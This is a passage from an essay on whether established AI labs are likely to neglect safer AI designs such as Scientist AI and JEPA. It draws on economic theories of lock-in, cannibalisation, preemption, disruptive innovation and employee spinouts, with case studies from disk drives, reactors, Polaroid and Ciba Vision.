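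But GPUs are programmable, and *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that people use them for many model families. This tie therefore looks weak for the main safety proposals. V-JEPA 2 consists of transformers, Scientist AI could use them too, and engineers can put a verified gate around any network. The tie is stronger for weight-sparse transformers, because GPUs need special software to stay efficient when most connections are missing.

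Expertise is harder to measure. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) argue that companies and universities have trained a workforce for the current paradigm, who are best placed to contribute new ideas within it. They cite 6.8 million enrolments in Coursera's AI courses in 2023 as evidence of the demand. But an introduction to machine learning would also be useful for most of the alternatives. An engineer who can keep a training run stable across thousands of chips could presumably do the same for Scientist AI. Safety staff might lose more, because much of what they have spent years learning about how language models fail might not apply to a JEPA.

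Predictable returns are probably a stronger tie. Caputo (2025) writes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that forecasts from the scaling laws have let companies make massive investments "with relative confidence about what they're getting". Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of training a leading model grew 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024, or about a thousandfold in total.

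But Caputo also describes how labs changed course when the forecasts seemed to disappoint. By January 2025, several leading labs were reportedly unhappy with the results of their latest big runs of pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies turned to reasoning models, which do more computation while they work out an answer. This suggests that labs can change their methods quickly when the old ones falter. The change was easier because they could add reasoning to models they already had, whereas a design that has to start from scratch can't build on those models.

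There is less direct evidence about products and customers. Caputo points out that models that do valuable work, such as programming, will keep attracting investment. Shah and colleagues count the tools and agents around language models as part of the current paradigm, and customers who have built software on these would presumably dislike rebuilding it. A lab might also worry that a new product would take profitable sales from its old one (cannibalisation).

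Still, customers depend mostly on what a system does, and much less on how it works inside. Railways are similar. Puffert recounts that the engineer George Stephenson took the distance between the rails from coal tramways near Newcastle. More than half of the world's railways still use that distance, because trains have to fit the track and lines have to connect, but the locomotives have changed completely. Similarly, a lab could probably replace an ordinary language model with a diffusion model without troubling its customers much, since both take in and produce text. It couldn't so easily replace an agent with a system that only makes predictions.

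### Google DeepMind's case against alternatives

Shah and colleagues also argue more generally that the current paradigm will remain dominant. Their Claim 4 is that it has a first-mover advantage in expertise and capital. Developers have made large infrastructure commitments that are costly to change, and the infrastructure would be difficult to use as efficiently for a new paradigm. Claim 5 is that continued progress will reduce the incentive to invest in alternatives. Unproven paradigms are riskier, foundational research takes longer to pay off, and abandoning the current paradigm could strand assets that developers have already bought.

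They give a counterargument to claim 5 themselves. If leading models need exponentially more computing power, and therefore more capital, a design that achieved the same for less money would become more attractive. On balance, they still expect the current paradigm to attract the vast majority of research investment. Even if they are wrong, this incentive favours cheaper designs, so it would help a safer design only if that design also needed less computing power. A system that has to check every action with a predictor or a verifier may well need more.

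Google DeepMind uses the argument to decide which safety research to do. It thinks powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so it concentrates on "anytime" measures, which it could quickly apply to the way it already builds models. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that some other approaches could offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but say it is unclear whether these will be ready in time. They write that the company would have to fundamentally reconsider its plans if a new paradigm took over.

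This is a reasonable policy for a company that expects to keep building language models, but the forecast behind it is partly circular. If every leading lab neglects alternatives because it expects the others to do the same, the alternatives will remain immature. Claim 6, that there is little evidence of mature alternatives with similar promise, would then be true even if those alternatives were good. Arthur noted in 1983 that expectations about which technology will prevail can be self-fulfilling even when they have little basis.

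The argument also covers fewer designs than it might seem to, because Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm very broadly. They describe it as an approach that relies on more computation and data, on learning and search, and on more efficient algorithms. Their examples of alternatives are emulations of human minds and systems that make minimal use of learning. Scientist AI and JEPA both learn from large amounts of data, so they would probably count as part of the current paradigm. If so, the argument doesn't show that either would struggle.

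Several of a large lab's reasons for sticking with its current design would also apply to a spinout. A new organisation has no existing assets that a different design would devalue, but its investors would face the same risk and long wait, and it would have to hire from the same workforce.

### How light water won

The light-water reactor is a well-known example of a technology that may have won because of its head start. It uses ordinary water to cool the core and to slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction. Other designs use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or gas and graphite. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, used the theory of increasing returns to explain why light water dominated the market even though it was considered inferior to other technologies. He attributed its dominance largely to early adoption and heavy development by the US Navy.

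The Navy needed a reactor that would fit inside a submarine, a constraint that power stations don't have. After the reactor succeeded at sea, the Atomic Energy Commission asked a Navy-led team to build a power plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, according to the Naval Submarine League, an association of submarine supporters. The plant began supplying electricity in December 1957, and its type of light-water reactor is still dominant worldwide. A report from NREL, the American renewable energy laboratory, describes the country's commercial light-water reactor as largely an outgrowth of the submarine programme.

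The Navy paid for the first adoptions of light water, which is A in the example above, for reasons that had little to do with electricity. Similarly, computer gamers paid for much of the early development of the chips that now give transformers an advantage. But light water never eliminated its rivals. Canada kept building heavy-water reactors and Britain built gas-cooled ones, both with government support.

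### When is it a mistake to stay?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that markets often get stuck with the wrong technology. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, a past choice has lasting effects but is still a good one. In the second, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time. In the third, people stay with a worse technology even though they know, or could have found out, that a better one is available at a worthwhile cost. Liebowitz and Margolis regard only the third as a market failure, and they know of no convincing example.

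Their main reason is that somebody could make money by correcting the mistake. If A has stopped improving at 15, a company that owned B could pay the first three adopters slightly more than 6 between them and recover the money from later ones. This would be worthwhile if it expected enough later adopters and could charge them for the benefit. Liebowitz and Margolis also discuss video recorders. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years before VHS went on sale there in 1977. VHS could record for longer, and it was outselling Betamax within months.

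Puffert replies that the disputed cases usually involve imperfect foresight, and that people may settle on one technology before anyone knows which is better. Liebowitz and Margolis would agree that this happens, but they would call it second-degree path dependence and say that the market did as well as it could with the knowledge available.

The choice of light water may well have been bad luck of this sort. In the 1950s, nobody knew how a gas-cooled reactor would perform with as much development as light water had received. Liebowitz and Margolis say nobody can prove or disprove what a century of investment would have done for electric cars, and the same is true of neglected reactors. But their confidence in markets is less relevant here, because government bodies paid for so much of the early work. The American government could have run longer trials of several designs before the industry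 settled on one. Each trial would have provided evidence about a design's merits that no single electricity company had much reason to pay for.

The objection is more persuasive when applied to AI labs' own gains and losses. Language models are still improving, so a rival design that started behind and only improved at the same rate would never repay the cost of switching. A rich lab that expected another design to overtake language models could afford the early losses, and would then have a lead in the better technology. If no leading lab has switched, the simplest explanation may be that none expects to make more money by doing so, and they could easily be right.

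They are also better able to find out than the reactor builders were. A lab can train a series of small models on a new design, measure how fast they improve with computing power, and compare the trend with that of language models. The trend might not continue at full size, but the test would be cheap for a firm that spends billions. Bengio estimated that his proof of concept would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If a lab never runs such a test, it can't reasonably claim later that nobody could have known.

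However, all these payoffs go to the adopter. VHS won because buyers wanted longer recordings and could easily check which machine offered them. AI buyers can't easily tell whether one system is less likely than another to cause a catastrophe, and most of the victims would be people who had never bought the system. Liebowitz and Margolis expect those who would benefit from a better technology to pay for the change. Here that means nearly everybody, including people not yet born, and they have no practical way to pay a lab to switch. No one clearly owns the alternative either, because LawZero has published its theory and other organisations could profit from whatever it managed to prove.

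A lab's choice can therefore be commercially sound and still bad for everyone else. Economists call this an externality, and it can occur without any lock-in. It would affect a spinout that had to sell products to survive just as much as the lab its founders left.

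## Do successful firms neglect new technologies, as the innovator's dilemma says?

In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Harvard Business School professor Clayton Christensen argued that well-managed companies pass up new technologies that would have been profitable, and later lose their markets to the firms that adopted them. If AI works the same way, an established lab might miss a safer design even when adopting it would be profitable. The argument doesn't cover a lab that turns down a safer design because it would lose money on it, since that isn't a business mistake.

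### Following the best customers

Christensen based his theory mainly on the makers of hard disk drives. The disks shrank in steps from 14 inches across to 8, then 5.25, 3.5 and 2.5. A drive of a new, smaller size held less data and cost more per unit of storage, so the established makers' best customers had little use for it. It appealed to people building smaller computers, who cared more about size. The small drives then improved until they held enough for larger computers too, and the firms that had started with them took over much of the market.

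Christensen recounts, as one example, that engineers at Seagate, a leading maker of 5.25-inch disk drives, had built 3.5-inch prototypes by 1985. Seagate's main customers made desktop computers and wanted more capacity in the usual size, so it put the project aside. Newer firms sold 3.5-inch drives for portable computers, and those drives were soon good enough for desktops too.

Seagate had the engineers and the prototypes. Its managers had also asked their customers what they wanted, as business schools recommend. This is the dilemma in Christensen's title. He and his colleague Joseph Bower wrote that such a loss of leadership "has little to do with technology itself". They blamed the way firms allocate money, because a project that no important customer has asked for rarely gets funded.

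Christensen called an innovation sustaining if it improves a product in ways that existing customers value. A disruptive innovation starts out worse by their standards but is simpler, cheaper or more convenient for other customers. He also thought that sustaining improvements usually make a product better than most of its buyers need, so those buyers will then accept a simpler product that used to be too weak for them.

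Christensen counted 129 firms that entered the disk drive industry between 1976 and 1995, and 109 of them failed. Start-ups as a group displaced the old firms, but anyone who left an established company to join a start-up would probably have seen it fail.

### When the parts stay the same and the connections change

Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, offered an explanation that doesn't depend on customers. They distinguished the parts of a product from the way the parts fit together, which they called its architecture. (This is broader than the word's usual meaning in AI.) An innovation can change either, both or neither. Most of their examples come from a company that makes large ceiling fans:

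| | Connections stay the same | Connections change |
|---|---|---|
| **Ideas behind the parts stay the same** | Incremental: a better blade | Architectural: a portable fan |
| **Ideas behind the parts change** | Modular: digital instead of analogue dialling in a telephone | Radical: central air conditioning |

Everyone at the fan company can see that central air conditioning is a threat, because it needs compressors and refrigerants that the company knows nothing about. The threat from a portable fan is harder to see, because it has a blade, a motor and a control, like the old fan. But its motor sits in the room next to the blade, so the motor's size and weight affect the rest of the design in new ways.

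Henderson and Clark thought that once an industry has settled on a dominant design, firms lose the ability to notice changes in how a product's parts fit together. Early cars had petrol, electric or steam engines, and steering wheels or tillers. After petrol cars became standard, engineers stopped reconsidering the type of engine with each new model and worked on improving the parts. A firm's knowledge of how the parts fit together then becomes built into its habits, such as which teams talk to each other and what information they ignore. When the connections between parts change, some of those habits become misleading. Because most of the firm's knowledge is still useful, people can take years to find out what no longer applies.

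Xerox invented the core technologies of the plain-paper copier. In the mid-1970s, competitors began selling copiers that were much smaller and more reliable and required little new science. Xerox took almost eight years to produce a competitive product, and lost half its market share in that time. RCA's engineers built a portable transistor radio in the mid-1950s, but the company saw little reason to pursue a product that seemed inferior. Sony entered the American market with such radios, and for many years made them with technology licensed from RCA.

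Scientist AI could be this kind of innovation for an established lab, which knows most of the parts well but would have to connect them in a new way. A lab might try the method and finish by tuning the model on user ratings, as it does with every model. It might never realise that this tuning breaks the rule against training on the effects of answers, and so removes the basis of the safety argument.

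This is speculation, though, and the comparison has limits. Xerox did eventually make a small copier, so the theory predicts delay and wasted effort more than permanent failure. AI's dominant design is also recent, and many senior researchers worked on other designs before it. The labs' quick move to reasoning models suggests that their habits are less fixed than those of a decades-old copier company.

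### What a new product is worth to the firm that has the old one

Economists can explain much of the same behaviour without assuming that anyone makes a mistake. Suppose an incumbent earns 100 from its old product and would earn 120 from a new one if it had the market to itself. If an entrant introduces the new product instead, the two firms compete, and the incumbent earns 40 and the entrant 50.

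| | Incumbent earns | Entrant earns |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody introduces the new product | 100 | 0 |
| The incumbent introduces it | 120 | 0 |
| The entrant introduces it | 40 | 50 |

With no entrant in sight, the new product is worth only 20 to the incumbent, because most of the 120 replaces profit it already had. If the product costs 30 to develop, the incumbent won't develop it. A firm with no old product would count everything it earned as a gain. This replacement effect, which Kenneth Arrow described in 1962, is why cannibalisation makes incumbents slow.

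The threat of an entrant changes the calculation. If the incumbent does nothing, it will now earn 40 instead of 100, so introducing the product first is worth $120 - 40 = 80$. That is more than the 50 it is worth to the entrant, and the incumbent should be willing to spend more to get there first. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument for preemption in 1982. In general, if $\pi_M$ is what the incumbent earns with the new product to itself, and $\pi_I$ and $\pi_E$ are what the two firms earn when they compete, then the incumbent has more to gain than the entrant whenever

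$$\pi_M - \pi_I > \pi_E, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \pi_M > \pi_I + \pi_E$$

This is usually true, because competition lowers prices and two rivals tend to earn less together than one firm would alone. Here they earn 90 together, while one firm would earn 120. But the entrant has to be a real threat. If development cost 60, the entrant would lose money and stay out, so the incumbent could safely keep selling its old product.

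An incumbent can preempt an entrant without using the product it buys. Suppose that the new product would earn only 90 on its own, while everything else stays the same. The incumbent would rather keep selling the old one, which earns 100. But if an entrant could otherwise bring the new product to market, the rights to it are worth $100 - 40 = 60$ to the incumbent, more than the entrant's 50. The incumbent's best move is to buy the product and shelve it. A safer AI design that is a little less profitable than the present one could also be bought and shelved.

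Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly"*, objected that the argument assumes nobody can sell a patent after winning it. If firms can, then an entrant that develops technology more efficiently than the incumbent always wins the race, and preemptive patenting never happens. One firm still ends up with the whole market, but the entrant is as likely to buy the incumbent's patent as the incumbent is to buy the entrant's. In the example, the entrant could develop the product and sell it to the incumbent for anything between 50 and 80, leaving both better off. Similarly, a spinout might be the better place to explore a safer design even if an incumbent ends up owning it. But allowing patent sales doesn't prevent shelving. If the product would earn only 90, the incumbent would still pay up to 60 for it and then leave it unused.

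### Which force was stronger in disk drives?

The replacement effect slows incumbents and preemption speeds them up. Their development costs might be lower than an entrant's because of their experience, or higher because large organisations are slow, so we can't tell from theory alone who will move first. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, tried to measure the three forces separately in the industry Christensen studied.

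In a draft of the paper, Igami (2013) found that, across all changes of disk size, only about half of the incumbents ever made drives of the next size, and those that did so did it about two years after the entrants. The data came from the *DISK/TREND Reports*, an annual trade publication that tracked the world's manufacturers from 1977 to 1999. For the main analysis, Igami used the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998, because both sizes went into desktop computers and competed directly.

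The analysis has three steps. Igami first used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers switched between the two sizes, which determines how much a firm's new drives would eat into sales of its old ones. From this and a model of competition, he worked out production costs, and then the profit each firm would make for any number of competitors. The last step was to model the firms' decisions. Each year, a firm that made only old drives could leave the industry, carry on, or pay a one-time cost to add the new drives. Leaving out random differences between firms, it chose the largest of

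$$\phi, \qquad \beta\,E\!\left[V^{\text{old}}_{t+1}\right], \qquad \beta\,E\!\left[V^{\text{both}}_{t+1}\right] - c_t$$

Here $\phi$ is what the firm gets if it sells its business, $V^{\text{old}}_{t+1}$ and $V^{\text{both}}_{t+1}$ are the firm's values from next year on if it makes only old drives or both kinds, $\beta$ discounts future money to its present value, and $c_t$ is the cost of adoption in year $t$. Potential entrants had a similar choice between paying to enter and giving up. Igami searched for the adoption costs that best explained what the firms did.

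Cannibalisation brings $V^{\text{both}}$ closer to $V^{\text{old}}$, so the firm gains less from adopting. Preemption increases the gain, because a firm that adopts can discourage others from entering. Igami simulated the industry again with firms that ignored one incentive at a time, and compared the results with the original model.

Igami found that incumbents had a substantial cost advantage over entrants and strong reasons to preempt them, but were still reluctant to innovate. Cannibalisation can explain at least 57% of the gap in innovation between incumbents and entrants. The 2013 draft put the share at 51% or more, so it depends somewhat on details of the model, but it is at least half in both versions.

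This is some of the best evidence that incumbents hold back for financial reasons. It also counts against the idea that they are simply too clumsy to innovate, since their estimated costs of innovating are lower than the newcomers'. Igami suggests that a substantial part of what researchers had taken for organisational inertia may be reluctance to cannibalise existing sales.

But the model can't test Christensen's explanation directly, because it assumes that every firm correctly foresees demand and production costs, so no manager can misjudge a new market. Disk-drive makers also largely agreed on which products were coming next and had to decide only when to make them, whereas AI labs disagree about whether Scientist AI or JEPA would work at all. A lab that neglects one of them might be protecting its revenue, or it might doubt the science, and we can't tell which from the experience of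 disk-drive makers.

### How many of Christensen's cases fit his theory?

Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor applied the theory to many other industries, from department stores to airlines. In 2015, Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested 77 of their cases in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review. They identified four elements of the theory and consulted 79 experts, mostly academics and authors of industry histories, about whether each case had them. Where experts on the same case disagreed, King and Baatartogtokh counted the answer that favoured the theory. *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption*, a reply by the economist Joshua Gans on the blog Digitopoly, lists the totals:

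| Element of the theory | Cases, out of 77 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 | 69% |
| The improvements overshot what customers needed | 17 | 22% |
| Incumbents were able to respond | 47 | 61% |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 48 | 62% |
| All four | 7 | 9% |

Amazon, Salesforce and the accounting program QuickBooks were among the few cases that fitted the theory completely. In many other cases, established organisations failed for reasons that seem obvious afterwards. Post offices had neither the skills nor the freedom over prices and labour to compete with email. American law schools couldn't move their teaching online without risking their accreditation. One expert on health care doubted that surgery had improved beyond what patients needed, since that would seem to mean the risk of death was too low.

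Overshoot is a big reason for the low total. Only 17 cases had it, so at most 17 could have fitted all four elements. Gans thinks this element is a side issue, because a firm can serve its customers well and still get into trouble. He would also treat the first element as a condition for applying the theory, which leaves 53 cases, and ask how many of those incumbents failed. He wanted a stricter test of failure, too, since King and Baatartogtokh counted any firm that lost substantial market share. Based on the four totals alone, anywhere from 24 to 48 of the 53 could have floundered, so the theory could be mediocre or very good.

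Baatartogtokh answered in a comment that overshoot is central to the theory, because it is supposed to explain why incumbents leave parts of the market open. He also pointed out that Christensen and Raynor had picked the 77 cases themselves. The second point is stronger, because people choosing examples for a book tend to pick ones that fit their theory. The theory probably does worse in the industries they left out.

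MIT Sloan Management Review published three more replies in 2016, under the title *Debating Disruptive Innovation*. Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere, of IE Business School, and the lawyer Martin Bienenstock disagreed with the study. Ezra Zuckerman, of MIT, wondered whether both sides were overlooking the most important parts of the theory. Vázquez Sampere complained that the theory has more than four elements, that over 40 articles had already tested or challenged it, and that 79 experts were too few for 77 industries. With about one expert per case, one mistaken opinion can change a result. But random mistakes wouldn't make overshoot disappear from 60 cases, and adding elements would only make cases that fit the whole theory rarer. *Disruptive Innovation* (2018), a review by Christensen and colleagues, treats the paths of product improvement and incumbents' responses as areas for further research.

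The theory has been difficult to use for forecasting. In 1995, Christensen and Bower warned that disk-drive companies were neglecting 1.8-inch drives just as they had neglected earlier sizes. A marketing executive at one of the companies disagreed in print, and they replied that he was making exactly the mistake they had described. But manufacturers stopped making 1.8-inch drives, while the 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch drives survived. King and Baatartogtokh also describe a start-up with a camera as thin as a credit card, whose managers hoped that the big manufacturers would ignore it. One manufacturer noticed, brought out a better camera and drove the start-up out of the market.

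The pattern exists, but it seems too rare to assume in any particular industry. King (2017), in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, accepts that the seven matching cases prove the pattern sometimes occurs, and treats the theory as a warning about one way to fail. An incumbent can also fail after doing what the theory recommends. Kodak took digital photography seriously and for a time led the North American market for digital cameras, with a 28% share. It still went bankrupt, partly because digital cameras had narrow margins and did not bring in film sales. Its rival Fujifilm used its knowledge of chemicals to make other products, such as coatings for flat screens, and prospered.

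King and Baatartogtokh explain at least 30% of the 77 cases as something like a gold rush set off by new opportunities. Incumbents joined in as readily as anybody and often chose sensibly, but a newcomer usually found the best idea because far more newcomers were searching. This is a good reason to want safer AI designs from outside the big labs, even if the labs are perfectly open-minded. It is also a reason to want many outside attempts, most of which will fail.

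### Would a safer AI design be disruptive?

Christensen's disruptors were usually cheaper or simpler than the products they replaced. Most of the safer AI designs are neither, because checking every answer or action takes extra computing power. V-JEPA 2 looks more like a disruptor because it learned to control robot arms from very little robot video, but that efficiency has nothing to do with the guardrails that are supposed to make such a system safe.

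A more expensive design could still win customers if language models already did more than buyers need. Christensen thought that once a product does everything buyers need, they choose by reliability, then convenience, then price. Language models may have reached that point for simple jobs, such as summarising an email. But many customers still pay extra for more ability in programming and research, and a safer but less able design would probably lose them.

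A disruptor also needs customers while its product is still worse than the usual one. For JEPA, these might be robot makers, who need a system that predicts how objects will move and have little use for one that writes essays. AMI Labs, LeCun's company, could improve its design by selling to them before competing for office work. This is the closest match to the disk-drive story, but robot makers would buy the design because it suits robots, and they might not care whether its constraints hold in unusual situations.

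The market for the other designs is less favourable to new firms. People who want proof that a system is safe tend to work on aircraft, medical devices or secure computers. They are demanding and often have large budgets, and Christensen's theory predicts that established firms will compete hard for such customers. An established firm could also serve them by putting a verified gate around its existing language model instead of replacing it.

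Whether a safer design threatens a lab's revenue depends on how people use it. A guardrail that checks a language-model agent adds to the product without cannibalising it, and might let the lab sell the agent to customers who would otherwise be too nervous to buy it. A diffusion model that replaced an ordinary language model would cannibalise it, but labs already replace their own models every few months because they would otherwise lose customers to competitors. A system that only predicts would at present be a poor substitute for an agent, so it threatens little of a lab's revenue, and the lab has little reason to fear it or to adopt it.

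Competition between labs also weakens the incentives in the worked example, which had only one incumbent. Suppose four labs each earn 25, and an entrant with a safer design would reduce each of them to 10. Keeping the entrant out is then worth 15 to any one lab, less than the 50 the entrant would earn, so no lab would outbid it on its own. A lab that bought the design and shelved it would protect its three competitors at its own expense. Shelving is also impossible once a design is public. Buying LawZero, for example, wouldn't make its published theory secret again, although a firm could still hire its researchers and give them other work.

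By the same reasoning, cannibalisation should hold a lab back less when most of its new sales would come from competitors. But the effect may not disappear, since the disk-drive industry had many established manufacturers and Igami still found that cannibalisation explained most of their delay.

Safer AI differs most from small disk drives in whether customers will pay for it. People with portable computers wanted 3.5-inch drives and paid for them, and the manufacturers used the money to improve the next ones. Buyers of AI will pay for some kinds of safety, because a company doesn't want an agent that deletes its files and a hospital doesn't want one that invents a dose. But a catastrophe would mostly harm people other than the buyer, so a lab can't count on sales to fund improvements to a design whose main advantage is making catastrophe less likely. A lab that led the market for such a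 design might, like Kodak, have a good product but not enough revenue.

A government could change this by making developers pay for the risks their systems impose on others. In the earlier example, the old product earns 100 and the new one would earn 90. If the old product also imposed risks worth 30 a year on other people, and the developer had to pay for them, the old product would be worth only 70. A safer product that still earned 90 would then be worth adopting, even if no entrant was likely. But this requires pricing the risk, and nobody knows how to do that reliably for an AI catastrophe. Ordinary liability, under which a firm pays after the damage is done, is also limited by what the firm owns, so the worst disasters would still cost it far less than they cost everyone else.

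## What have separate units and spinouts achieved in other industries?

A company that fears its old business will stifle a new one can give the new one its own staff, budget and measures of success. In *The Ambidextrous Organization* (2004), O'Reilly and Tushman use the term "ambidextrous" for companies that do this well. The new unit is separate from the old business, except that its head works closely with the company's other senior managers. It can then use the company's money, expertise and customers without having to adopt its habits. If this works reliably, an established AI lab could develop a safer design in such a unit without anyone having to leave.

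### Units that stay inside the company

O’Reilly and Tushman followed 35 attempts at breakthrough innovations by 15 business units in nine industries, and sorted them by how the company had organised the work:

| Structure | Attempts | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary departments | 7 | 25% |
| A team drawn from several departments | 9 | None |
| An independent unit outside the management hierarchy | 4 | None |
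| A separate unit joined to the parent at the top | 15 | Over 90% |

A quarter of seven isn't a whole number, so one or two of the ordinary departments must have succeeded. At least 14 of the 15 attempts that used the ambidextrous structure succeeded, compared with at most two of the other 20. Luck can't plausibly explain such a gap, but the way the researchers chose and judged the cases might. They looked for companies that were pursuing small improvements and breakthroughs at the same time, and they don't explain how they chose these 15 units. Their test of success was generous, since an attempt could count if the product sold or if the company put what it had learned to practical use. Senior managers may also be more likely to give a project's leader a place in senior management if they already believe in the project.

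The projects that changed structure partway through are more persuasive evidence. Eight moved to the ambidextrous structure, and seven of them then did much better. Three moved away from it, and two of those did much worse. However, companies tend to reorganise projects that are going badly, and some of those projects would have recovered anyway.

The newspaper USA Today shows how much judgement it takes to sort these cases. In 1995 it started an online service on a separate floor, with staff from outside. The service's head, Lorraine Cichowski, sat on the executive team, so it already sounds like a separate unit joined at the top. But the other executives saw the service as a competitor and gave it little help, and it ran short of cash and lost good people. Cichowski wanted to make it an independent company, but the publisher, Tom Curley, refused and replaced her. He also tied executives'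 bonuses to the combined results of print, online and television, and dismissed 40% of the executive team. The paper went on to make $60 million during the internet crash, when its competitors' profits plunged.

O'Reilly and Tushman treat only the second arrangement as ambidextrous. If they sorted the other cases the same way, a unit was more likely to be called ambidextrous when its colleagues were helping it, so the label partly describes success instead of explaining it.

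But they also found that ordinary departments did as well as separate units when a company meant the new product to replace an old one directly. This finding can rest on only a few cases, since so few ordinary departments succeeded at all. Still, it suggests that a separate unit may offer the least advantage to a lab that wants to replace its language model with a safer one, which is the case where a safer design would matter most.

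### Polaroid and Ciba Vision

Polaroid sold its instant cameras at or below cost and made its money on the film. Its sales grew by 23% a year from the late 1940s to the late 1970s, according to Davies in *Technology & Strategy*, an MIT lecture. Giovanni Gavetti, who has studied the company, describes its work on digital imaging in the Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind*. Polaroid began investing in the technology in the early 1980s. Its researchers first tried to build a digital camera that printed its own pictures, but the technology wasn't ready. They then left out the printer, and by 1993 they had a working megapixel camera for ordinary consumers, arguably the first anywhere.

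Digital cameras used no film, but Polaroid's senior managers still expected to earn their profits from film and other supplies. They overruled the company's digital group, which had to work on a digital X-ray machine instead. The machine flopped, and Polaroid went bankrupt in 2001.

In *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, Tripsas and Gavetti (2000) used Polaroid to study how managers' beliefs affect a firm's ability to adapt. They published a year before Polaroid's bankruptcy, so they can't have chosen the company because of it. Gavetti later concluded that Polaroid failed because its managers refused to change their beliefs. But Kodak's bankruptcy suggests those managers may have been right that there was little money in digital cameras.

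Ciba Vision, which made contact lenses, did much better. In 1987 its larger rival, Johnson & Johnson, introduced a disposable lens that threatened Ciba Vision's conventional ones. Four years later Ciba Vision's president, Glenn Bradley, started six projects, four for new products and two for new manufacturing processes. He gave them the whole corporate research budget and cancelled dozens of smaller projects to free the money. Each project had its own research, finance and marketing staff. One team worked in Germany, and another had a separate building in Atlanta. The project leaders reported to a vice president who knew the old business well, and managers' rewards depended mainly on the results of the whole company. Over ten years, annual sales rose from about $300 million to more than $1 billion.

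Structure was only part of the difference. At Ciba Vision, Bradley controlled the budget and wanted the new lenses, whereas Polaroid's researchers had to persuade managers who didn't want the digital camera. A competitor was also already attacking Ciba Vision's main product. And daily disposable lenses suited its business model because customers throw them away and buy more, while Polaroid's camera would have ended the repeat purchases on which the company depended.

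Polaroid explored digital photography successfully but then declined to adopt it. A separate unit at an AI lab could likewise succeed with a small version of Scientist AI, and then have to convince executives who expect to make their money from agents. The unit's independence would help little, because those executives decide what the company sells.

### Arguments that end in a new company

When managers turn an idea down, its supporters sometimes leave and build it themselves. *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009) collects short histories of 30 spinouts in cars, semiconductors and lasers, many of which began this way. In 1906 the sales manager and the chief engineer of Olds Motor Works left after the owners withdrew support for their four-cylinder car at the last minute. Spectra-Physics considered shrinking a laser used in scanners but decided against it.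 A manager from the project left to help found Uniphase, which succeeded with lasers small enough for hand-held scanners.

Fairchild Semiconductor, Silicon Valley's first major chip company, produced 24 spinouts. Its head of research, Gordon Moore, did not see the full potential of the integrated circuit, and in 1961 two groups left to found their own companies. Moore left too in 1968, partly because Fairchild was failing to bring new products to market, and co-founded Intel.

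Klepper and Thompson turn this into a mathematical theory. A firm has to choose a strategy $x$ without knowing the best one, $\theta$. Its value is

$$v = A - (\theta - x)^2$$

where $A$ is what it would be worth with the best strategy. Each manager $i$ has an estimate $\theta_i$ of the best strategy, and the firm follows a weighted average of these estimates. A manager leaves when

$$(\theta_i - x)^2 \ge k$$

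with $k$ standing for the cost of starting a new firm.

Suppose three managers think the best strategy is 0 and a fourth thinks it is 4. If all four have equal influence, the firm chooses 1. The fourth manager believes this mistake costs $(4-1)^2 = 9$, and will leave if starting a new firm costs 8. If that manager had half the influence, the firm would choose 2, the apparent cost would fall to 4, and the manager would stay. A lab could therefore keep a dissenter without agreeing completely, as long as it moved far enough toward the dissenter's view.

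The theory has to explain why the managers don't talk until they agree. This version assumes that one manager has better information than the rest and that the others don't realise it. Because the theory assumes that the person who leaves is better informed, it can't be evidence that people who leave tend to be right. In earlier work, Klepper and Thompson assumed instead that everyone is overconfident. Under that assumption, people would still leave over disagreements, but they wouldn't necessarily know more than the colleagues they left.

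Disagreements over technology also led to only some of the spinouts. Of the 13 Silicon Valley companies in the study, six began at least partly with a technical dispute, such as whether to pursue integrated circuits. The others arose from quarrels over pay, personal tensions, or conflict with a new owner or chief executive. Across several industries, firms produced more spinouts around the time another company bought them, especially if the buyer came from a different industry.

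Thompson and Chen, in *Disagreements, Employee spinoffs and the Choice of Technology*, point to many spinouts whose founders wanted to continue with a technology that their employer was abandoning. That could matter for AI if the older method were the safer one. If a lab moved its models to latent reasoning, for example, some of its researchers might leave to keep building models that reason in readable text.

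### What disk-drive founders took with them

The disk-drive industry, which Christensen and Igami studied, has also produced some of the most detailed evidence on spinouts. *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance* (Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues, 2004) traced the origins of the 153 firms that entered the industry from 1977 to 1997. Forty were spinouts, meaning that at least one founder had worked for an existing disk-drive maker in the year before and no such maker owned a share. The others were firms from other industries, start-ups by outsiders, and ventures backed by an existing maker.

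To measure technical skill, Agarwal and colleagues compared how densely each firm's drives stored data with the best drives of the same size on the market. A score of 1 meant that a firm matched the best in every size it made. Allowing for differences such as age and sales, spinouts scored 0.14 higher than outsiders' start-ups. Ventures with an established backer scored 0.13 higher, so they were about as good technically as spinouts. But spinouts were quicker than outsiders' start-ups to bring out new disk sizes, while the backed ventures were not clearly quicker. Spinouts introduced all but one of the new sizes, even though an established firm had developed the technology. One of these spinouts was Conner Peripherals, whose founders came from Miniscribe and Seagate, which had both shelved their 3.5-inch drives.

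Founders seem to have taken useful knowledge with them, but the measured effect is modest. If one parent firm was at the technical frontier and another scored half as much, the estimates imply that their spinouts' scores would differ by about 0.08. Habits may have carried over more strongly. A third of the spinouts from firms that had been early with new disk sizes were early themselves, compared with 7% of other spinouts.

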